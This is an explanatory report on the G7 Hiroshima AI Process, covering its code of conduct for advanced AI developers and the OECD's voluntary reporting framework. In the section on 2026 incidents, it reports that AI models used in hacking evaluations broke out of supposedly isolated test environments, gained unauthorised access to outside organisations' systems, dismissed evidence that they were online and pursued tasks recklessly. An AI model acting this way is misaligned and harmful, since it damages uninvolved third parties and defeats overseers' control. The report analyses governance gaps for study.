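# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its Friends Group: members, workings and influence on rules for advanced AI

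## What the G7 set up in Hiroshima and why

The Hiroshima AI Process is a G7 initiative on advanced AI systems. These systems include the most capable foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. G7 leaders ordered the process at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. By December of that year, their governments had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses such systems, a code of conduct for the organisations that develop them, and a plan for winning support in other countries. None of this is legally binding, and much of the debate about the process is over how much voluntary commitments can achieve.

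### The G7, the OECD and rules that do not bind

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It is an informal group with no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each year one country holds the presidency, sets the agenda and hosts the meetings. Japan held the presidency in 2023, followed by Italy, Canada and France.

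The leaders publish their agreements in a communiqué, which is a political statement. States take on duties in international law chiefly by signing and ratifying treaties, and they do not ratify communiqués. Courts do not enforce a communiqué, and a later government may drop it without penalty, so only a country's reputation is at stake. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades each member on whether it keeps its summit promises, but the grades carry no consequence beyond publicity. The group's *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gave six of the seven countries full marks and Italy a partial mark on a pledge to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem", though the pledge was so loose that it was not hard to keep.

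Unlike the G7, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) was established by treaty and has a headquarters, in Paris, and permanent staff, who collect data, compare national policies and draft standards for governments to adopt. Most of its standards are recommendations, including the OECD AI Principles of 2019, on which the Hiroshima documents build. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) traces those principles back to 2016, when Japan held an earlier G7 presidency and proposed eight non-binding principles for AI research, including transparency, safety and controllability. Japan had therefore already seen one of its G7 proposals develop into a wider international standard.

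Lawyers call non-binding instruments "soft law" and binding ones "hard law". A legal duty applies to everyone within its scope and an authority can punish a breach, whereas breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty. For example, the G7 asks developers to report publicly on the limitations of their systems. A company that promises to do this and then publishes nothing may face awkward questions from journalists and customers. If a statute required the report, a regulator could demand it and fine the company for withholding it.

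Soft law can influence companies. In Japan, Yoshinaga argues, companies tend to follow government guidelines because they fear damaging their reputation, losing government support and prompting stricter regulation. Leading firms also sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which makes it harder for them to reject the guidelines later. But these pressures depend on a long relationship between Japanese ministries and Japanese industry, and the G7 has no comparable influence over the world's AI developers. Even in Japan, guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and malicious actors will not comply with them at all, notes Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

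### Why Japan wanted the process

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months heads of government were dealing with the public use of text and image generators. In April 2023 the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, put generative AI on the agenda of the Hiroshima summit. He told executives of regional newspapers that "international rules need to be created," according to BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). That same week, members of the European Parliament called for a world summit on the subject. When the G7 leaders met in May, artists were already in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work, and OpenAI's chief executive had just told American lawmakers that regulation was essential, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

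Kishida also wanted Japan to lead the response. He told the first meeting of the AI Strategic Council, a new expert panel, that Japan, as chair of the G7, had to "exercise leadership" in establishing rules, Nordot reported. The council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* listed a leading role in international rule-making first among its basic concepts, on the grounds that AI has no borders. The council wanted "guardrails" against leaks of confidential information, disinformation, cyberattacks and copyright infringement. It also wanted far wider use of AI, which it saw as a chance for renewed growth in a country with a shrinking working population.

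Ichikawa offers a less flattering reason for the emphasis on international rules. Japan cannot set standards through the size of its market, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the European Union does. It has therefore concentrated on interoperability, the degree to which work done to meet one set of rules also counts towards another. A Japanese developer that sells in Europe and America gains if one risk assessment satisfies both. Ichikawa concludes that Japan's strategy is more concerned with interoperability than with reducing the risks of AI at home. The order of priorities in the panel's summary partly supports this reading, though the summary also includes a substantial list of domestic risks and ways to respond to them.

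Interoperability also suited Japan's position between the other members. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the panel, placed Japan between countries that promote the use of AI and those that lean towards regulation. In May 2023 the European Union was moving towards adopting what would be the first major AI law, while Japan preferred guidelines. Shared principles let both sides keep their methods, which a binding G7 rule would not have allowed.

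### From May to December 2023

On 19 May the leaders discussed digital policy over a working lunch and agreed that their ministers should take up generative AI quickly and report within the year, according to the summary in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). In paragraph 38 of the G7 communiqué of 20 May, they told the relevant ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process" through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that runs practical AI projects. The possible topics they named were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other information manipulation from abroad, and responsible use. They added that the members' "approaches and policy instruments" might differ, a reservation that the G7 repeated in its statements for the rest of the year.

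Officials scheduled their first working meeting for 30 May, according to VnExpress' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*. Over the summer, OECD staff compiled a report on the risks and opportunities that the members considered most important. The ministers received it on 7 September and published ten draft principles for developers. In their statement that day, G7 (2023), they also promised a code of conduct and explained that the leaders' reservation meant each jurisdiction could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or both.

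The draft changed over the next seven weeks. In September the ministers had left copyright and data protection for further consideration, but the final list included an eleventh principle on both. The G7 also added incident reporting. Other wording became softer. The draft's call for developers to advance "alignment with" recognised technical standards became a call for their adoption "where appropriate". The principle on research priorities no longer mentioned environmental risks. During the same weeks Kishida discussed the process at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, an open United Nations meeting. He promised there to draw on views from outside the G7, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023).

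The leaders released the guiding principles for developers and the code of conduct on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit. The code is voluntary, as the leaders only "call on" developers to commit to it (G7, 2023). In a later article for readers abroad, the Japanese government described the code as a list of actions that developers "must abide by", but no G7 text creates such an obligation.

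In the same statement, the leaders told their ministers to complete a wider package by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed this package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December. The leaders endorsed it on 6 December in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023).

Seven months is fast for an agreement among governments, and Matsuo considered the speed important in itself because the technology was moving so quickly. The absence of binding duties surely helped, since no parliament had to approve anything. Officials have also stressed that the framework was a "first", though their claims differ in scope. The Japanese government has called it the world's first international framework for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, although the OECD had adopted its AI Principles four years earlier. The ministers claimed only that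 it was the first successful international framework to combine guiding principles with a code of conduct for advanced AI.

### The parts of the Comprehensive Policy Framework

The framework has four parts, which the ministers set out in an attachment to their G7 (2023) statement of 1 December.

The **OECD report** on generative AI supplied evidence meant to give the members a shared understanding of the technology before they negotiated over what to ask of developers. It identified concerns across the G7, including disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security, and also listed gains in productivity, health care and climate policy.

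The **guiding principles** describe responsible conduct in general terms. The October version addressed only developers. In December the ministers extended its 11 principles to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI systems, as far as each principle is relevant to their role. This includes people who use open-source models. The ministers also added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and on sharing information about new risks. How much an actor should do depends on the system's risk and the actor's part in it. The principles are voluntary, but the ministers wrote that they could inform the "more enduring and/or detailed" regulation that members might develop later.

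The **code of conduct** turns the principles for developers into 11 more detailed actions. It is the part meant for the companies that build the most capable systems, and the only part the G7 asks organisations to commit to. The drafters kept some wording abstract so that parties with different views could accept it. Matsuo still considered it an achievement that they agreed on as much detail as they did, including examples of the risks that developers should examine.

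The last part, **project-based cooperation**, gathers practical work that could make the principles easier to follow, especially work on establishing where content came from and labelling AI-generated content. It funds no new institution and sets no rules. The projects include a Global Challenge on trust in the age of generative AI, which the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO support as a way to test ideas for countering disinformation. The ministers also listed two existing arrangements between members, one between the United States and the European Union on AI research, and one in which the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada fund AI for development.

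The ministers called both the principles and the code "living" documents, which the G7 would review as the technology changed.

### Milestones after 2023

The December statement also set out a work plan for the Italian presidency of 2024. The ministers planned to seek support from governments outside the G7 and, with the OECD, to propose ways of holding companies to account for applying the code. The later structures grew from those two aims. In 2024, Kishida announced the Friends Group at the OECD in Paris (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the launches of early 2025 on the process's website. In November 2025, OECD staff presented proposals for changing the reporting framework, according to a briefing the ministry gave the following month. Version 2.0 of the framework came later.

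| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | Friends Group begins with 49 countries and regions |
| 7 February 2025 | OECD launches the reporting framework for the code of conduct |
| 27–28 February 2025 | Partners' Community begins at a Friends Group meeting in Tokyo |
| After November 2025 | Version 2.0 of the reporting framework |

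## What the code of conduct asks of AI developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and lists 11 actions. Each action has a one-sentence heading, nearly identical to the matching guiding principle, and a few paragraphs of explanation. The code is meant for companies, universities, public bodies and charities that develop "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 calls on them to "abide by" the actions at every stage from design to use, and to do more where the risks are greater.

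*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that the code is more specific than many other sets of AI principles about who should act and what they should do. But the word "must" appears only once, in a reminder that states must meet their obligations under human rights law. The wording for organisations is weaker, and the code uses "should" even for obeying the law.

| Wording | Example | What it demands |
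|---|---|---|
| "commit to" | Investing in safety research (action 8) | A promise by any organisation that adopts the code |
| "should" | Publishing transparency reports (action 3) | The normal expectation, from which a developer needs a reason to depart |
| "are expected to" | Disclosing governance policies (action 5) | Much the same as "should" |
| "should endeavor to" | Building tools that detect the developer's own AI content (action 7) | A serious attempt, whatever the result |
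| "are encouraged to" | Safeguards for copyright (action 11) | A suggestion |

Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible" appear throughout the code, and they can remove the obligation that a strong verb implies. In action 1, for example, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A developer could keep that promise by considering a risk and deciding that it does not apply.

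### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

**Action 1**, the longest, asks developers to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks" throughout development, before deployment and after it. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The tests should take place in "secure environments" and at several checkpoints, particularly before a system goes on the market. Developers should then fix what they find, and document their datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can trace a fault to its source.

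The G7 lists seven kinds of risk for these tests to cover. The first four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; dangers to health and safety, including those that arise when a system uses tools or controls physical equipment; and models that copy themselves or train other models. The other three are bias and breaches of law, threats to democratic values and human rights, and a chain reaction that could harm a whole city, field of activity or community.

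A developer that commissioned outside red-teaming on the relevant risks before a launch, and kept dated records of the results and fixes, would have a good claim to have carried out action 1, while one that only ran its own automated tests would not. The text sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark, so cases in between are hard to judge. The OECD's reporting questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, is more concrete. Companies can tick boxes for independent red-teaming, impact assessments and automated monitoring, and can state whether a national AI safety institute took part.

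**Action 2** asks developers to monitor systems in use for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and to take "appropriate action". A staffed reporting channel and a record of repairs would be reasonable evidence of this. The G7 also wants outsiders to be able to find and report faults, perhaps for a reward, but organisations are only "encouraged to consider" such schemes, so a company can follow the text by considering a bounty programme and rejecting it.

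### Public reports, shared information and internal policies

Under **action 3**, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, likely effects on society and the results of red-teaming. Developers should keep it up to date and write it clearly enough for users to understand.

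This is the easiest action for an outsider to check, because anyone can see whether a report exists. It is harder to judge whether the report contains "meaningful information". *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compares several policies with its own list of what such reports should contain. It finds 12 of the items in the G7 code, 30 in the EU's AI Act, nine in Canada's voluntary code and five in a US executive order. All 12 items in the G7 code are meant for the public, whereas the AI Act also directs some information to governments or other firms.

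Under **Action 4**, developers should share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academia at any stage of a system's life. This includes evaluation reports and information on security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should also create or join bodies that work on common safety practices. Under the action's heading, they are asked only to "work towards" sharing and incident reporting, and what they share should not compromise intellectual property. A developer that joined an industry forum and told its members about a serious fault would be following Action 4. The G7 does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, whereas California law allows 15 days and New York law allows 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

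Under **action 5**, developers should "develop, implement and disclose" policies on governance and risk management. The policies should explain who is accountable for risks and how the organisation assesses them, "where feasible" throughout the system's life. Developers should also train staff in their duties and disclose, where appropriate, privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

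### Security and content labelling

Under **Action 6**, developers should "invest in and implement robust security controls" against intruders, hackers and disloyal employees. The most important thing to protect is the model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers should store and work with the weights in a secure environment that few people can access. They should also have a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, review their defences regularly, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

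The G7 says a company's insider-threat programme should match the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. A developer that guards its model weights less carefully than its product plans therefore falls short. The action applies well before release, as soon as the developer has anything worth stealing.

**Action 7** applies mainly to the outputs of a finished system, though developers have to build the means of marking them beforehand. Developers should "develop and deploy reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarks (signals hidden in an image, sound or text), where technically feasible. The hidden data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to provide a tool that lets people check whether content came from their system. A working watermark with a public detector would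 satisfy most of this. However, the G7 does not define "reliable", so it is unclear whether a watermark that disappears when an image is cropped would qualify. The G7 only encourages visible labels and notices that tell users they are dealing with an AI system.

### Research, global challenges, standards and data

The last four actions are less demanding in practice, even where their wording is firm. In **action 8**, organisations "commit to" conducting and investing in research on safety, security and trust, and on key risks such as bias, disinformation and harm to children. They also promise to invest in tools that reduce risk and to manage environmental effects. But the G7 doesn't specify how much they should spend, either as a sum or as a share of their budget. A laboratory with hundreds of safety researchers and a firm that funds one university project can therefore both claim to comply.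 The only basis for distinguishing them is the word "prioritize" in the action's heading.

Under **Action 9**, developers should prioritise systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", especially the climate crisis, health and education. They should also support digital literacy and work with community groups to choose which problems to work on. The action applies when a company decides what to build. It is more a statement of purpose than a safety measure, and almost any firm with a medical or educational project could claim to follow it.

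**Action 10** encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. Subjects include watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. Sending engineers to a standards committee would count, as would adopting a published standard for testing.

The last action in the code, **action 11**, covers data protection and intellectual property. It applies first in a system's life, when developers collect data and train the model. The explanation encourages developers to manage the quality of their data, reduce harmful bias, and respect privacy and copyright. One possible measure is testing whether a model reveals confidential data. Apart from the line on obeying the law, the explanation contains only encouragements and examples. This caution is unsurprising, since the ministers had left copyright and data protection unsettled only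 weeks before the G7 published the code.

### How the guiding principles differ

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* share the code's 11 headings but have much shorter explanations. Only the code includes the list of seven risks, the call for secure test environments and the four kinds of information for transparency reports.

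The code is more detailed than the principles, but some of its wording is weaker. In the principles, the G7 wrote that organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". The code lists such transparency as one of several measures that "could" be appropriate. The introduction to the principles rules out systems that "enable criminal misuse", whereas the code rules out those that "promote" it. The difference is large for a general-purpose model, which may well enable some crime without promoting any. The published texts do not explain either change.

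The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* followed about a month later, on 1 December 2023. The title of the October principles named only developers, though one sentence extended them to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The December text addresses all AI actors directly and repeats the 11 headings without their explanations. It encourages them to read the October text in light of their own role and capacity. The G7 recognised that only developers can carry out some parts. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system cannot secure the model's weights, but it can monitor the system for errors and report them.

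The general proviso that actors apply the principles "when and as relevant and appropriate" covers all but the twelfth, which concerns digital literacy and shared warnings about risks. The twelfth is also the least demanding. Under it, actors should "seek opportunities" to improve their own understanding and, where appropriate, that of others.

### What the text leaves open

The code does not define which systems are "advanced". It has no threshold for computing power, no test of ability and no list of models. This has one advantage, since a threshold fixed in 2023 would probably look arbitrary by now. But because "most advanced" is a relative term, a developer slightly behind the leaders can plausibly argue that the code does not apply to it. The OECD's reporting framework does define advanced AI systems, but so broadly that even a simple spam filter would qualify. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*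 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the OECD's definition as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

The G7 also does not specify how much risk is too much. Under the code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and those that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights are "not acceptable", but there is no measure for either adjective. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, asked companies how they define unreasonable risks. In version 2.0, the OECD asks for the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, or for a company's decision process if it has no formal thresholds. Each developer therefore sets its own limit, so two companies could find the same dangerous ability in their models, make opposite decisions about release,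 and both be consistent with the code.

Without a threshold, the code also leaves unclear when a developer should stop. The introduction says organisations should not develop or deploy unacceptable systems, but none of the 11 actions tells them to pause training, cancel a launch or withdraw a model. Action 1 calls for mitigation but does not cover what happens if mitigation fails. Action 3 comes closest to a decision point, asking developers to publish the red-team results on a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". That phrase implies that somebody decides whether the model is fit, but the code does not specify who decides or what evidence they need.

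Checking compliance is also largely up to the developer. In the code, the G7 encourages self-assessment and promises to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" later. For the reporting framework that followed, the OECD's staff verify that an organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not examine whether the answers are true, so a place on the OECD's list does not certify compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but the evidence would usually have to come from outside the OECD, such as from a journalist, a former employee or the company itself.

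### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, endorsed the code within weeks of its publication. *Securing the Future of GenAI* records the company's statement that the code would "inform our development and deployment practices". OECD (2025) lists Anthropic among the companies that reported in the first round. Events at the company in 2026 are therefore a fair test of what the code requires of a developer that accepts it.

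Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking ability in exercises that an outside partner had built. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

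Action 1 applies most directly. Anthropic was doing much of what the G7 asks by testing for one of the listed risks before release, with outside help. The failure was in the test environment. A test range with an open internet connection is hardly a "secure environment" for a model told to break into computers, although the G7 never explains whether the phrase means keeping intruders out or keeping the model in. The first OECD questionnaire did not settle this, as it asked only when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all". Version 2.0, which the OECD launched two months before Anthropic's disclosure, lists network isolation and limits on outbound internet access among the possible measures.

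Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the error, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal it sooner. The records that action 1 calls for were useful, because the company found the first three incidents by searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of a similar escape by its own models prompted the first search. Under the code, developers should keep records of their tests, but the code sets no schedule for rereading them, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

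It is doubtful that action 2 applied. Its heading covers vulnerabilities and incidents "after deployment", but these tests were part of the company's routine checks before release, and one of the models was an internal research model. A serious incident in testing can therefore fall outside the action whose heading deals most directly with incidents.

Under action 4, Anthropic did fairly well once it started looking. It began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, notified its partner and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The code did not require any of those dates. The G7 names industry, governments, civil society, academia and the public as recipients of information, but it does not mention the people whose systems an AI model has damaged. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed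 the intrusions, so they depended on the company's decision to tell them.

The code also has no provision for correcting an incident report, which mattered here because the first report gave a milder picture of the risk than the correction did. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models' own tendencies. In September, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, tending to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

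In actions 5 and 6, the G7 asks developers to train staff and protect their own weights, servers and data. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so the company's security worked in that respect. But the tests harmed outsiders, whom action 6 does not protect. The code also sets no security conditions for the external testers that action 1 recommends. Anthropic has since written its own requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

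Another case shows that which rules apply can depend on who runs the test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. As a government body that did not develop the model, the institute would be subject only to the looser principles for all AI actors.

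Anthropic also took two important steps that are not among the code's recommendations. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its review began, and it agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Action 1 recommends outside testing of systems, but no action recommends an outside inquiry after something has gone wrong.

### AI agents and models used only inside a company

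The word "agent" does not appear in the code. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, for example by running programs or sending messages. Action 1 does list tool use, control of physical systems and self-replication among the risks to consider in testing, which was farsighted for 2023. But the code contains no matching controls. It has nothing on which tools an agent may use, when a person must approve its next step, or how to interrupt it. Action 7 has a similar limit, because a watermark can identify a picture that an agent made but not a purchase it made or a file it deleted.

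The OECD has tried to fill this gap through the questionnaire. OECD (2026) presented version 2.0 as keeping pace with agentic AI. The new questions cover limits on an agent's actions, human oversight, monitoring, logs and the risks from interactions between agents. The additions are sensible, but they apply only to organisations that choose to report. A company can also answer "not currently implemented" and still have a complete report, because the code includes none of these controls.

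Models that stay inside a company pose a harder problem. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear there first, because a company that automates its AI research can increase its lead over rivals. Internal systems may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Kwon and Casper give the example of "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request.

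Much of the code extends to such models. Actions 1, 5 and 6 cover the whole life of a system, and action 1 starts during development. Action 2 applies after "deployment including placement on the market", and the word "including" implies that deployment covers more than placement on the market. Stix and colleagues found the same room for interpretation in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts they reviewed, where "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Little in the code's wording prevents a developer from applying it to internal models.

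A developer that did not want to apply the code to its internal systems could also find support in the text. The transparency reports in action 3 are for "new significant releases", so a company that never releases a model need not publish one. The testing checkpoints in action 1 fall mainly before deployment and sale. Kwon and Casper criticise binding rules for a similar assumption, because internal systems have no fixed release dates and can change continuously as staff retrain them and connect them to other tools. They add that public products leave traces, such as users' complaints and researchers' tests, while internal ones leave almost none. This lack of evidence matters even more under a voluntary code, because nobody has the power to demand the missing information. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies document a system's capabilities and safety measures before using it internally,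 and share this with selected staff and government agencies. Action 4 could accommodate this but does not specifically call for it. The code refers to unreleased models only once, in action 6, which mentions the risk of theft.

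## How companies report on the code and what the reports show

The G7 monitors the code of conduct mainly through the OECD's reporting framework. Organisations describe their own practices and the OECD does not verify the answers, so the reports show how companies want the public to see their safety work, and only sometimes how they do that work.

### From the pilot to the launch

In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring the code, and their officials asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society. It tested the draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). The organisations included developers of advanced systems, start-ups,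 universities and AI auditing firms.

The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September but still had to build an online form and compare the draft with existing reporting schemes, so that companies would not have to supply the same information twice. By the end of the year the G7 had agreed on the questions and the basic rules, according to a guide for new participants that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in June 2026.

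The framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Ten large companies had already promised to take part. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank from Japan. All ten submitted reports. Anthropic's and OpenAI's are dated 15 April, and Google's is dated 18 April.

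### How an organisation reports

An organisation can take part if its home country is a member of the OECD or GPAI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It does not have to build frontier models. The first round included a preparatory school in South Korea and a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees.

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections. The Japanese ministry's guide reproduces the OECD's account of which of the code's 11 actions each section covers.

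| Section | Questions | Main subjects | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Classifying risks, testing, outside experts | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | Mitigation, data quality, privacy, copyright, security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | Public documents on abilities, limits and data | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
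| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | Policies, staff training, incident records | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | Notices to users, labels, watermarks | 7, 10 |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | Research on safety and on risks to society | 1, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Social benefits, digital literacy | 9 |

Most of the questions are about how a company organises its work. For example, the OECD asked whether companies use metrics to evaluate risk and whether they keep records of how they deal with incidents, but it did not ask for the scores or the number of incidents. A company could therefore answer all 39 questions fully without revealing how any of its models performed in a safety test.

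The organisation fills in the form online and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then carry out formal checks. An answer that is only a link passes if the link works. The OECD publishes the report in full and adds the organisation's name and logo to a web page for participants. It may also request supporting material that stays confidential, or an extra submission between reports.

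The only penalty is removal from that page. The OECD can remove an organisation that gives inaccurate answers, acts in a way that contradicts its report, turns out to be in an ineligible country, ignores a request for an extra submission, or has not reported for more than a year. The last rule is stricter than the OECD's announcements, in which it only "invited" or "encouraged" organisations to update their reports annually. On 1 May 2026 the Japanese ministry still listed every organisation from the first round, though many had filed more than 12 months earlier, so the OECD does not seem to have removed anyone for lateness.

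A company that does not take part risks even less, because it has no listing to lose. Some laws require AI developers to disclose safety information, but those duties apply whether or not a company participates in the Hiroshima scheme.

### How many organisations have reported

Published counts of reports in the first round range from 17 to 25, mostly because organisations could file at any time and the sources counted on different days. A timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, records 17 reports online on 22 April 2025. The usual figure for the first batch is 19. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates that batch to April, while Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May. One more organisation had joined by June.

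| Date | Organisations | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 19 | 1.0 |
| June 2025 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 16 February 2026 | 25 | 1.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | 2.0 |

The twenty-fifth organisation was Infosys, an Indian technology company. Slides that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications prepared for a meeting in February 2026 show it as the only addition since early December. The OECD's study of September 2025 covered 20 reports, although the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives the impression that it covered all 25.

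The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, an article of 23 November 2026, draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The Japanese ministry's count for 2 October was also 31, including seven Japanese companies, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

The 25 and 31 organisations in the two rounds probably overlap a good deal, so adding the figures would count many of them twice. Of the first 25, 15 were on the OECD's list of organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0. The increase is also less impressive when compared with the number of pledges. The Japanese ministry counted 57 when the new version opened, so at least 26 of those organisations had not reported four months later. By contrast, all ten of the large companies that pledged early to report in 2025 did so.

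The number of Japanese companies reporting fell from nine in the first round to seven in the second, although Japan has promoted the scheme harder than any other country. 春夏冬 compares the 31 second-round reports with the first 19 from the first round, finds seven Japanese companies in each group, and concludes that all the growth came from abroad. That comparison leaves out two Japanese companies that reported later in the first round, which had 25 reports in total. Hitachi and NTT both reported in the first round and were missing from the list of pledges for the second.

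### Which developers are missing

The most conspicuous absences among American developers are Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, which develops the Grok models. Neither was among the first 25 or on the OECD (2026) list of pledges for version 2.0. IBM was also missing from both, although it had joined the Partners' Community, a group of companies and other bodies that support the process. Anthropic and Google reported in 2025 but were not on the pledge list. They may still report again, since a company can do so without pledging.

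Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada missed the first round and pledged to join the second. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which include some of the strongest competitors of the reporting companies, cannot take part because China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI and has not adopted the OECD's recommendation.

No organisation from the G7 members France, Italy or the United Kingdom reported in the first round, although Italy held the G7 presidency while the OECD was designing the framework and British organisations had taken part in the pilot.

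Bogen and colleagues, a team from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggest that a developer with good practices gains little by publishing a report if outsiders cannot tell a strong report from a weak one. Developers with poor practices then have a reason to oppose any change that would make the difference visible. Some specialised firms also thought the scheme was only for companies that build foundation models.

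Few people know the framework well, which further reduces the reward for taking part. Bogen and colleagues surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness among ordinary customers is surely lower, since the survey was of people interested in AI governance.

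### What the first reviews found

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first round, *How are AI developers managing risks?* It covers the first 20 reports, which came from technology and telecommunications companies and from advisory, research and educational institutions, and summarises the practices the organisations described under each of the seven themes. The OECD describes the results as "preliminary insights" on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page.

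According to the OECD, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology firms were generally further ahead. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure, and that organisations often cited European Union law as an influence on their governance.

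The OECD overstated this evidence in its press release, which opened with the statement that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis shows only that 20 organisations reported taking such steps. These organisations volunteered, and the study did not compare them with companies that did not take part.

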